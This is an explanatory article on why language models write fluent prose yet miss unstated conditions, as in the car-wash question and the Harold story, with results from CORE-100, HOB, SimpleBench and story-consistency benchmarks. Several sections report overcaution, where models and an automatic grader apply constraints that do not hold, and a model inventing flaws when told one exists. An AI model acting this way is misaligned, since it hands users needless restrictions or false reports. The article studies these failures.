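# Why language models can write fluent prose and still miss the point of a scenario

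## What does it mean for a model to write well and miss the point?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their prose is usually grammatical and well organised. Occasionally, though, a coherent passage describes something that could not happen or gives advice that defeats its own purpose. Such errors have little to do with grammar or book knowledge.

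An early example is a story that ChatGPT wrote in December 2022. A blogger named Marcello asked for a tale in which a goose tries and fails to prevent the end of the world, and published the result in *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* (2022). The goose, Harold, overhears older geese talk of a great darkness that will cover the earth and wipe out all life in its path. He flies for days and meets it at the edge of the world, where it consumes him, and the world ends. In the closing paragraph, Harold remains brave in defeat, and his bravery and determination "will always be remembered by those who heard his story."

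These facts cannot all be true. The darkness kills everything it reaches and the world is over, yet somebody has heard about Harold and will always remember him, which would require a survivor and a future. It is also unclear how anyone found out, since Harold has no companion at the edge of the world. Readers have to infer that nobody survived, because no sentence says so outright. This requires no special knowledge, though Marcello admits that he needed a second look himself.

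Each sentence is fine on its own. The phrase about defeat refers to the defeat in the previous paragraph, "his" can only mean Harold's, and admirers keeping a fallen hero's memory alive is a stock ending for such a tale. If Harold had died defending his pond from a fox, the same two sentences would have worked as the ending. Marcello calls the missing ability "board vision", after a chess player's grasp of the position. ChatGPT also lacked that grasp when he had it play out a game.

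One reader of the post objected that the story contains no error. Fables often end by addressing the audience, who are outside the story and so survive its apocalypse. Marcello had anticipated this reading and thought it far-fetched, because nothing in the text signals that the narrator has begun addressing anyone. The objection has some force, since a fable is a natural response to a request for a story about a goose, and a single story can't settle the question.

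The advice about the car wash is harder to defend. In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed.

Both texts have *surface coherence*, meaning their sentences are grammatical, on topic and smoothly joined, whether or not they fit the facts. But they fail at *situational reasoning*, which is working out what is true, possible or sensible in a situation, including what the text leaves unsaid.

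### Three kinds of error

Harold's story contradicts itself. Psychologists have long tested human readers with stories that contain a deliberate contradiction, and de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) gave such stories to language models in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*. In one story, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and then orders a cheeseburger and fries. In the other version, she has never worried about her diet and places the same order. The order is a problem only when it conflicts with what another sentence says about Mary, so checking each sentence separately would never find it.

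An answer of "walk" to the car-wash question contradicts nothing in the question, because the user never mentions where the car has to be. The right answer depends on this *hidden constraint*, an unstated condition that decides the matter, and the model overlooks it. The short distance is a *salient cue*, a prominent detail that suggests an answer, in this case the wrong one. Li and colleagues give other examples with the same structure, such as a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription and a cheap copy shop that cannot certify the document. A model can miss the constraint and still write sensible-sounding prose at length. In a sample answer from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), the chatbot called the question trickier than it sounds, listed its reasons for walking, and then allowed one exception, for a user who has difficulty walking.

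A model can also accept a false premise. A *false-premise question* assumes something untrue, impossible or meaningless, and the model errs by answering as though the assumption were true. A reply to Marcello's post says that ChatGPT, when given a consistent story and told to find the inconsistency, will make one up. This is an anecdote about an early version of the program, with no count of how often it happened. But it complicates the argument in the same thread over whether ChatGPT could find the real flaw in Harold's story, because a program that always reports a flaw will sometimes be right.

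These types of error overlap. The car-wash question offers walking as an option, so one could say it contains the false premise that walking would work. The contradiction in Harold's story appears only once the reader supplies an unstated fact, that the dead remember nothing. The labels are still useful for sorting experiments by where the tester put the difficulty, which may be in an earlier sentence, in unstated background, or in the wording of the request.

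Missing the point is different from making a plain factual mistake. If a model gives the wrong year for a battle, the situation it describes may still be possible, and the reader needs a reference book to find the mistake. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) treats false statements, often called hallucinations, as a shortcoming in world knowledge, and treats keeping track of a situation as a separate ability. Its example of a failure in tracking is "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." An encyclopedia would not help with this example or with the one about Harold. False premises are harder to classify, since the premise may itself be a factual mistake by the user, such as one about who won an election. The error of interest is then that the model goes along with the premise, which is most puzzling when the same model gives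 the right fact if asked directly.

### How a language model produces text

Language models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, developers give the model a massive amount of text, mostly from the web, and train it to predict each token from the ones before it, a task called *next-token prediction*. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, its many internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Pretraining doesn't directly check whether a passage describes a possible situation, although a model that could work this out would often predict better.

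Developers then train the model further, in a stage called *post-training*, to answer questions, follow instructions and reason. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements of sample answers to make the kind of answer they prefer more likely. ChatGPT had already gone through post-training when it wrote about Harold, so next-token prediction alone doesn't explain why it gave him admirers.

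When a user asks for a story, the model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. The last sentence about Harold was produced this way, one token at a time, with the whole story as input, including the end of the world. Because of the draw, the same question can get different answers. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the car-wash question ten times, and it chose driving four times. A single screenshot of a right or wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

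### What a reader builds from a text

Psychologists who study reading have terms for what is missing in these cases. De Langis and colleagues explain that readers establish *local coherence* by fitting new information to what immediately precedes it and is still in short-term memory, and *global coherence* by fitting it to relevant information from further back. Harold's last sentence fits the one before it, where he is brave in defeat, but clashes with the one before that, where the world ends. So global coherence can fail within three sentences.

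Readers need more than links between neighbouring sentences to understand a text. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, use an example from Samet and Schank in which two fishmongers fight in a little Danish town. One of them, Anders, has a cousin in prison. Anders was living in Italy at the time of a conviction, and he has a wife who lost her bathing cap and whose car is double-parked. Each sentence picks up something from the one before, but together they don't describe a situation that a reader could picture.

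Such a passage prevents the reader from forming a *situation model*, the psychologists' term for a mental representation of the people, objects, places and causes that a text describes, as distinct from a memory of the text itself. The term goes back to a 1983 book by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. *Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students* describes the three levels of Kintsch's later theory. The surface structure is the literal words and their syntax, the textbase is the connected ideas in the text, and the situation model adds the reader's background knowledge. A reader could have a complete textbase for Harold's story and discover only at the level of the situation model that its world is empty.

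A 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks, described by Zwaan and Radvansky, gives good reason to think that people do build something of this kind. Some participants heard that three turtles rested *on* a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. When tested later, they often believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. Other participants heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log, and they rarely made the corresponding mistake, even though the same pronoun had been changed. A fish that swims under turtles on a log must also swim under the log, but this doesn't follow if the turtles are beside it. People seem to have remembered the layout of the scene rather than the exact words.

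A situation model covers more than layout. *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* (Zwaan, 2015) describes a theory in which readers connect events along at least five dimensions: time, space, entity, causation and motivation. Both errors fit this scheme. Harold's admirers are entities that the story has already removed. In the car wash example, the person's destination and motive are right, but the car is still at home.

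Zwaan and Radvansky also distinguish situation models from *schemas*, which represent stereotypical situations. A schema represents how a restaurant visit usually goes, whereas a situation model represents one particular lunch. The idea that fallen heroes live on in memory is also a schema, and so, more loosely, is the habit of walking to nearby places. Both usually work, but the first fails in a story where the world has ended, and the second fails on an errand whose purpose is to take the car somewhere.

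Human readers sometimes miss such things too. In the 1992 study *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, many people who read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements missed the contradiction. When later asked to recall the text, those readers often gave only one of the two statements, gave neither, or explained the conflict away. The study attributes this to readers believing too strongly in their overall interpretation of the paragraph or in what they had thought beforehand. A fair test of a language model therefore needs human results for comparison.

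### Two kinds of competence

Fluent nonsense is surprising partly because people who write fluently about a subject tend to understand it. Mahowald and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume that whatever is good at language must also be good at thought. They distinguish *formal linguistic competence*, which is getting the language right, from *functional linguistic competence*, which is using language in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence draws on formal reasoning, knowledge of facts and common sense, keeping track of situations, and social understanding. Surface coherence is mostly evidence of formal competence, while situational reasoning is part of functional competence.

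The distinction comes from neuroscience. A network of areas in the human brain responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or logic. Some people who have lost nearly all language after a stroke can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. The language areas do not even appear to follow a story beyond a single clause; other regions seem to do that. This doesn't prove that language models must have the same division, and Mahowald and colleagues do not claim that functional competence is out of reach for a system that learns from text. They do give an example of such a division in models, which are sensitive to the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", yet may struggle to infer from an improvement in the syntax that the semantics has improved too.

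McCarthy and Hayes described a related problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They found that a program reasoning in formal logic needed an explicit statement of everything an action leaves unchanged, such as that a person who looks up a number still has the telephone afterwards. Philosophers widened this *frame problem* into the question of how any reasoner can tell which of the countless unstated facts matter to the task at hand, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* recounts.

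### The candidate explanations

There are several possible explanations for why a model that writes so well would miss the car or the end of the world. One is that its training objective, next-token prediction, rewards probable text, which does not always fit the situation. Another is that the model has the relevant knowledge but does not apply it while writing. The model may also settle on an answer without the intermediate reasoning that would have exposed the problem. Or the request may call for a style, such as the fable, or a role, such as the obliging assistant, whose conventions the model follows at the expense of the facts.

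## How often do current models miss an unstated condition, and how is that measured?

The post that made the car-wash question famous appeared on Mastodon on 15 February 2026. Four days later Opper, a company whose software connects developers to many language models, published a larger test. Wunderlich, who ran it, put the question to 53 models with no other instructions and had each choose "drive" or "walk" and explain why. In a single run, 42 models chose walking and only 11 chose driving.

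Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, Wunderlich then asked each one ten more times. Five models chose driving every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33 never did, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every model from Meta and Mistral. The remaining 15 gave mixed answers. GPT-5, for example, was right seven times out of ten. Across all 530 calls, 106 answers (20%) were correct.

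The models' reasons are often more informative than their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car has to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Two models from the search company Perplexity, Sonar and Sonar Pro, answered correctly in the single run, but they argued that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace them takes energy, and that a 50-metre drive therefore pollutes less. In the ten repeats, Sonar made the same argument every time but concluded that the user should walk. So at least two of the 11 correct answers were based on reasons unrelated to where the car was.

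Many people replied that humans would fail the question too, so Opper had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, put the same question and the same two options to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% chose driving, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. In his table of scores, seven of the 53 models beat that figure over ten runs and 46 fell short of it, though he writes that 48 did.

The 71.5% is the share of people who chose driving when each answered once, whereas GPT-5's 70% is how often a single model chose driving in ten tries. The human figure doesn't show how many people can work out that a car has to be at the car wash, because participants had two buttons and little reason to think hard, and some may have misread the question or understood it differently. Still, the result shows that not everybody gets this right at a glance.

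### Retests since February

In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (May 2026), Christopher Horrocks reported 51 new runs in ordinary chat apps, using a similar question in which a dirty car is 100 feet from the car wash. He scored 21 of them as failures. With reasoning mode off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking in identical words, so he suspects a shared response path rather than four separate mistakes. Mistral's new default model failed in all three of its modes, though its predecessor had passed in two of three. Horrocks ran most configurations only once, so any single result could be luck, but his data give no sign that the problem simply disappears with each new release.

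Opper has since run other, undated polls on the original question. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll of 50 models, 36 of the 49 votes went to walking. In a smaller Opper poll, all six models chose driving, but Sonar Pro cited web pages about the "car wash test" to support its answer and added that most AI models fail it. Once a test question goes viral and its answer is widely discussed online, a model can find the answer by searching, or learn it in training, without working it out.

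Nobody seems to have published a retest on the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Even a perfect score on the original wording would prove little. Better evidence requires new questions with the same structure and a better way of scoring them.

### Why a right answer can mislead

The right answer to every question in Wunderlich's test is "drive", so a model that always chose driving over walking would score ten out of ten without taking the car into account. Something like this may explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, got a perfect score while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro got four out of ten, but the test can't confirm it.

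Li and colleagues address this by asking each question in two versions. In the *Active* version, the hidden constraint applies, so a user who wants a clean car should drive. The *Removed* version keeps the salient cue but changes one fact so that the constraint no longer applies. For example, the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so walking is fine. A model that takes into account why the car is needed should change its answer, whereas one that tends to recommend driving in general will not.

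For each model they estimate two probabilities from repeated samples, averaged over the scenarios:

- p_A is the probability of choosing the option that respects the constraint (here, driving) in the Active version.
- p_R is the probability of choosing that same option in the Removed version, where it is the wrong one.

Their measure of *selectivity*, S = p_A − p_R, can be above zero only if a model's choice depends on the constraint. A model that always gets both versions right scores 1 − 0 = 1. One that always drives scores 1 − 1 = 0, one that always walks scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

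*Balanced accuracy* puts selectivity (S) on the scale of percentages correct by averaging the accuracy on the two versions. Accuracy is p_A on the Active version and 1 − p_R on the Removed version, so balanced accuracy is (p_A + 1 − p_R)/2, which equals (1 + S)/2. The model that always drives gets 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

On CORE-100, the most careful of the tests, GPT-5.4 had p_A = 0.92 and p_R = 0.31. Its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy was (1 + 0.61)/2, or about 0.81. Claude Opus 4.6 had p_A = 1.00 and p_R = 0.18, which gives a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Opus never missed a constraint that applied, but in 18% of the Removed trials it behaved as though one applied when none did, an error that the Active questions alone would not reveal.

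Accuracy on the Active questions (p_A) overstates the performance of a model that errs on the side of caution, applying constraints wrongly more often than it misses them. p_A exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between the rate of wrongly applied constraints (p_R) and the rate of missed ones (1 − p_A). The two scores agree when these rates are equal. The gap is about 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and 0.09 for Opus.

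### Moving the car wash further away

Comparing two versions of a question can show whether the constraint makes a difference, but it can't show how the constraint competes with the cue. To measure that, Li and colleagues used seven *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Five are from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the other two are OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers gave each model the question and the start of a reply, ending in "Final:", and recorded the probabilities of WALK and DRIVE as the next word instead of letting the model write an answer. The score is log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE), so a positive score means WALK is more likely and zero means the two words are equally likely.

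Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all six phrasings of the question. They did little better on two similar errands, filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across the three errands, they preferred driving in only 9 of 108 cases.

The researchers then varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. The car wash score fell with distance along much the same S-shaped curve as the coffee shop score, only lower, and the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. If the models had treated the constraint as decisive, distance would hardly have mattered for the car wash, and its score would have stayed below zero throughout.

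At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. These scores correspond to odds in favour of walking of more than 4,000 to 1 and about 130 to 1. The purpose of the trip therefore had a large effect, but the model still strongly favoured walking to the car wash. It switched to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

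GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Its curve had the same shape as the others but started lower, because it only weakly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (a score of 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1). A modest effect from the constraint was therefore enough to bring its score below zero, in favour of driving. Its success was also fragile. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different format, it chose driving only once in ten tries.

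Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint influences the decision but doesn't determine it. The flat line they use as the ideal is perhaps too strict. A sensible person might also be somewhat more confident about driving if the car wash were 10 kilometres away, which is fine as long as the answer at 50 metres is right. Li and colleagues also varied the price of a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, or the distance over which a customer would have to carry a heavy purchase. The curves again had similar shapes, yet most of the models tested preferred the right option at every value. So a model that weighs a constraint against a cue can still choose correctly if it gives the constraint enough weight, which the models usually didn't do for the car wash.

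The method also doesn't let the models write out their reasoning before answering, so it measures something like a first inclination. It covers no commercial chatbots, because the companies that run them don't provide the necessary probabilities.

### Which conditions do models miss?

To see how far the problem extends, Li and colleagues wrote a set of 500 prompts that they call the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, and ran 14 models on it, ten times per prompt. In 142 of the prompts a hidden constraint conflicts with a salient cue, such as a short distance, a low price, a quick method or a business whose name sounds right for the job. On these, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. That is far better than the 20% in Wunderlich's test, which suggests that the viral question is unusually hard for models rather than typical. The average hides large differences between types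 of constraint:

| Type of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed at that hour | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Scores on it ranged from 29.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 60%. Nineteen of the scenarios had versions with a strong, medium and weak cue. The car wash, for instance, was 50 metres from the front door (strong), a ten-minute walk away (medium) or two miles away (weak). Accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium and 84.3% with the weak. This fits the distance sweeps,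 and here the models wrote their own answers.

HOB also contains 141 rewritten prompts without the constraint. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these than on the originals, and average accuracy was 73.9%. The rewrites changed a lot besides the constraint, so the lower scores may not mean that the models were too cautious. The two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 pairs that the researchers later checked were close enough to count as a minimal change.

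Grading is another source of error. HOB's free-form answers were graded by a language model that was given a description of the constraint. Two human annotators checked 300 responses and agreed with the model's grades about 90% of the time, but less often on prompts without the constraint. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100 that they already knew to be right or wrong. When the instructions described the constraint from the Active version, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. When the instructions contained only the question, the right answer and the response, it made no errors. An automatic grader can therefore be overcautious in the same way that the test is supposed to detect in other models.

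### CORE-100

CORE-100 is a set of 100 scenarios in which the Active and Removed versions differ as little as possible. In one pair, the only change is from a couch, which is far too heavy to carry, to a lamp. The two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average. Claude drafted the texts, but people chose which scenarios to keep and which answers were right. Five raters judged each version of 141 candidates, and a scenario was kept only if at least four of them agreed on the better action in each version. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. People made all these decisions before any model was given the questions.

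In July 2026, Li and colleagues ran ten models on the scenarios, sampling each version seven times. Each answer was a choice between two options, so a simple program could read it without a judge.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
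| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so accuracy on the Active questions overstated every model's performance. Using balanced accuracy instead also changes the ranking, moving Opus from first place to fourth and DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second. The gaps at the top are small, though. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity, 0.82 to 0.92, includes the scores of several other models and of the human raters.

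The human figure of 0.867 is a little too high for a fair comparison because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios, and questions that people disagreed about were left out. The raters were also trained and paid, and they chose the constrained option in 96.5% of the Active versions, compared with 71.5% for the people who answered Rapidata's single question. The two groups saw different questions under different conditions, so neither figure is *the* human error rate. Whether a model does better than people depends a good deal on which people it is compared with and how carefully they were reading.

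People could also disagree about how much the excess caution matters. Selectivity counts both errors equally, but one is often more harmful than the other. Someone who walks to the car wash comes home with a dirty car, while someone who drives there for a gift card still gets it and only wastes a little petrol. By that standard, Opus might be a better adviser than DeepSeek R1 despite ranking lower, because Opus made only the cautious kind of error. Equal weighting makes more sense for measuring whether a model has understood the situation, since both errors are answers that don't fit the facts.

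The balance between the two errors also depends on the questions. A companion study, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), tested 14 models on a different version of the 100 scenarios. Seven models did clearly better when the constraint applied, as one would expect of overcautious models. Five did about equally well with and without it, and the two GPT-OSS models did clearly better without it. It seems safer to say that models err in both directions than that caution is always the larger problem.

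Models miss the same kinds of constraints in CORE-100 as in HOB. Pooled over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 in the 16 scenarios where an object has to be present (Active presence) and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other types. Errors in the opposite direction were spread fairly evenly across types. GPT-5.4 was an extreme case, choosing the right option in 47% of its answers to the Active presence questions and practically always on the rest. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

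Li and colleagues write that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem, which is true on average, but results vary widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every Active presence question right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96%, while Llama 4 Scout got 28%. The researchers acknowledge that the fame of the original question could have raised scores on the Active versions. Fame alone would be less likely to produce the right answer in both versions of a pair. By the summer of 2026, some models reliably noticed when an object had to be present, while other widely used models still failed about half the time.

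### SimpleBench

CORE-100 is too new to show how scores have changed over time. The most useful test for that is SimpleBench, a set of everyday puzzles about space, time and social situations, along with trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, it has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Its creators wanted questions that are easier for ordinary people than for models. Nine people with no special training averaged 83.7%.

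OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the early leaders in 2024, scored 41.7%, about half the human figure. The newsletter writer Doroshenko recorded that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 81.9% and overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 79.6%. Two models had passed the human baseline by 8 September, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, while GPT-6 Astra was just below the baseline at 83.6%. SimpleBench's own introduction still lists Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%, and describes people as ahead of every model tested.

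Models have clearly improved a lot since 2024, but how they compare with people is much less certain. The human baseline comes from nine participants who answered 25 questions each, or about 225 answers. Even if those answers were all independent, the margin of error would be nearly five percentage points either way, and differences between the participants make the true uncertainty larger. Fable 5.1's lead over them is 2.9 points, which is within that margin. The best models of September 2026 were therefore about as good as this small group, but there is too little data to show that they were better than people in general.

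SimpleBench also tests models differently from CORE-100. Its standard prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning who always picks the most realistic answer, and asks it to think step by step. A person who wants advice about an errand is unlikely to begin like that. The questions also don't come in pairs, so a model that had learned to expect a trick could gain points on trick questions without losing any on plain ones. High scores show that the strongest models can solve most such puzzles when the prompt puts them on alert, but not whether they would notice the same difficulty in the middle of an ordinary conversation.

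### From test questions to ordinary requests

These percentages don't estimate how often chatbots give bad advice, because test designers look for questions that cause trouble, and some choose questions specifically because models fail them. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, for example, introduces a benchmark whose questions were chosen using a strong model's failures, and states that it isn't meant to measure how often such failures occur in everyday use. Small changes to the prompt can also change the results substantially. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no correct answers in 20 tries with the bare car-wash question, but answered correctly 85% of the time with a more structured prompt.

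Converting CORE-100 scores into an everyday error rate requires knowing f, the share of requests in which a hidden constraint rules out the obvious answer. Nobody has measured f. Given a value for it, the error rate is f × (1 − p_A) + (1 − f) × p_R. If the constraint applied in nine out of ten requests, GPT-5.4 would be wrong in roughly one case in ten. If it applied in only one out of ten, GPT-5.4 would be wrong in nearly three cases out of ten, mostly through needless caution. These estimates cover only requests that resemble the test, with two options and a tempting shortcut, and most of what people ask a chatbot looks nothing like that.

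There is good reason to think that f isn't zero. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) applies the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers give only as much information as they think the listener needs. People therefore tend to leave out the facts most familiar to them. A refugee without papers may ask how to feed a family and not mention the papers, because that restriction is part of daily life. The benchmark contains 400 such requests, based on situations in United Nations and human rights reports. *HEARSAYBENCH* also tested whether leading models could write the messages, and found that they tended to state the constraint outright, hide it too well or describe the situation as an outsider would.

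The constraints in those requests are harder to infer than the need for a car at a car wash, but the messages often contain clues. Someone who describes an elaborate workaround for a simple problem has probably found that the simple solution isn't available. A model that assumes the usual circumstances will recommend the simple solution anyway. This is a more serious version of the same error, and a chatbot's user may not be able to notice it.

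*FDE-Gym* (2026) had models build systems for a client, with the rules of the job either stated at the outset or left for the model to discover by asking. On the same 20 tasks, leaving out the rules lowered the average score of three leading models by 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.39). Each model fully solved 11 to 13 tasks when the rules were stated and 1 to 7 when they were not.

This differs from the car wash because common sense alone would not have supplied the missing rules. Part of the drop comes from the benchmark's penalty for taking up people's time with questions. But the models also delivered worse systems, even though they asked far more questions, averaging 11 to 13 per task instead of 4 to 7. The car-wash tests and CORE-100 require a model to answer immediately, whereas in ordinary use it could ask where the car is.

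## Can models find the contradictions they write into stories?

One commenter on *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* gave Harold's story back to ChatGPT, told it that the last paragraph contained a subtle continuity error, and asked what it was. ChatGPT correctly answered that nobody would be left to remember Harold. The commenter thought this plainly contradicted Marcello's claim that a language model alone cannot properly grasp the end of the world.

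A second commenter disagreed, arguing that the prompt had revealed that there was an error and which paragraph it was in, and that a program people mostly use for writing should avoid such errors. The commenter also thought ChatGPT's success with Harold was partly luck, because it invents plausible errors even in stories that have none, so it will often name the real one when there is one. But the commenter conceded that luck wasn't the full explanation, since the program still has to rank the real error as more plausible than the alternatives.

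The two were arguing about different abilities, one about finding an error and the other about avoiding it. A third ability is noticing, without any hint, that a story contradicts itself. A writer can have one of these abilities without the others. Many novelists publish contradictions that they would recognise at once if an editor pointed to the page.

### Writing a consistent story

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some supply only a premise, while others supply an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an ending to connect. A checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini searches each finished story for 19 kinds of contradiction and quotes the passages that conflict. In one example, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his hospital file and Robert Wilson on his identity card.

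Longer stories offer more chances to slip, so the score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, averaged over a model's stories:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.54 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
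| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.30 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but only because it wrote about 1,200 words when asked for at least 8,000. GPT-5 wrote at full length, and the checker found about one error for every eleven stories.

Contradictions are probably more common than the reported rate suggests, because the checker misses many of them. Li, Guo and colleagues tested it on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. It found 550 of them, and 88% of the errors it flagged were real. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found only about 14% on average. They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so their score mainly shows how much a hurried reader overlooks. If the checker does equally well on errors that models make naturally, the true rate is about 1.6 times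 the reported one (0.884/0.550).

The gap may be much larger than that. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the checker and revised its instructions. They counted each kind of error once per story, as ConStory-Bench's own code does. In stories written in a single pass, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 5.4 errors per 10,000 words and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 6.2. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, kept o4-mini as the checker and got 1.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same type of request. The 1.3 figure comes from only five stories, but differences between the stories are unlikely to fully explain a nearly fivefold gap for the same model.

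DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably counts too many errors. When Wan and Chen planted contradictions in stories, it reported each one as about four kinds of error on average. The true rate may well lie between the two checkers' figures, so it is unclear whether a good 2026 model contradicts itself in most long stories or only in a few. Comparisons that use the same checker are more reliable than any absolute rate.

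### What goes wrong, and where

Both checkers found mostly errors of fact and time. For GPT-5.6 Luna, Wan and Chen's checker reported 3.1 errors of time and plot and 2.5 errors of factual detail per 10,000 words, compared with 0.9 in characterisation and 0.03 in style. The most common error was a number that didn't match an earlier one.

Many of these errors conflict with a distant part of the story. In ConStory-Bench, a contradictory date or season was on average 30% of the story's length away from the fact it contradicted, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. Shifts in narrative perspective conflicted with text only 5% away, so they look more like local mistakes.

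For six of the seven kinds of contradiction that Li, Guo and colleagues list, the average position is between 34% and 49% of the way through a story. These averages don't quite support their conclusion that contradictions cluster around the middle, because errors spread evenly over a story would average 50%. If both conflicting passages fell at random points, the later one would come two thirds of the way through on average. So the reported contradictions come rather early, either because models make more of them there or because the checker misses more in the later parts. *When Stories Evolve* (2026), which followed simulated stories for 20 steps, found no concentration in the first half for the strongest models. Stopping after 10 steps would have missed 56% of these models' contradictions, and 37% of those from a group of Qwen models.

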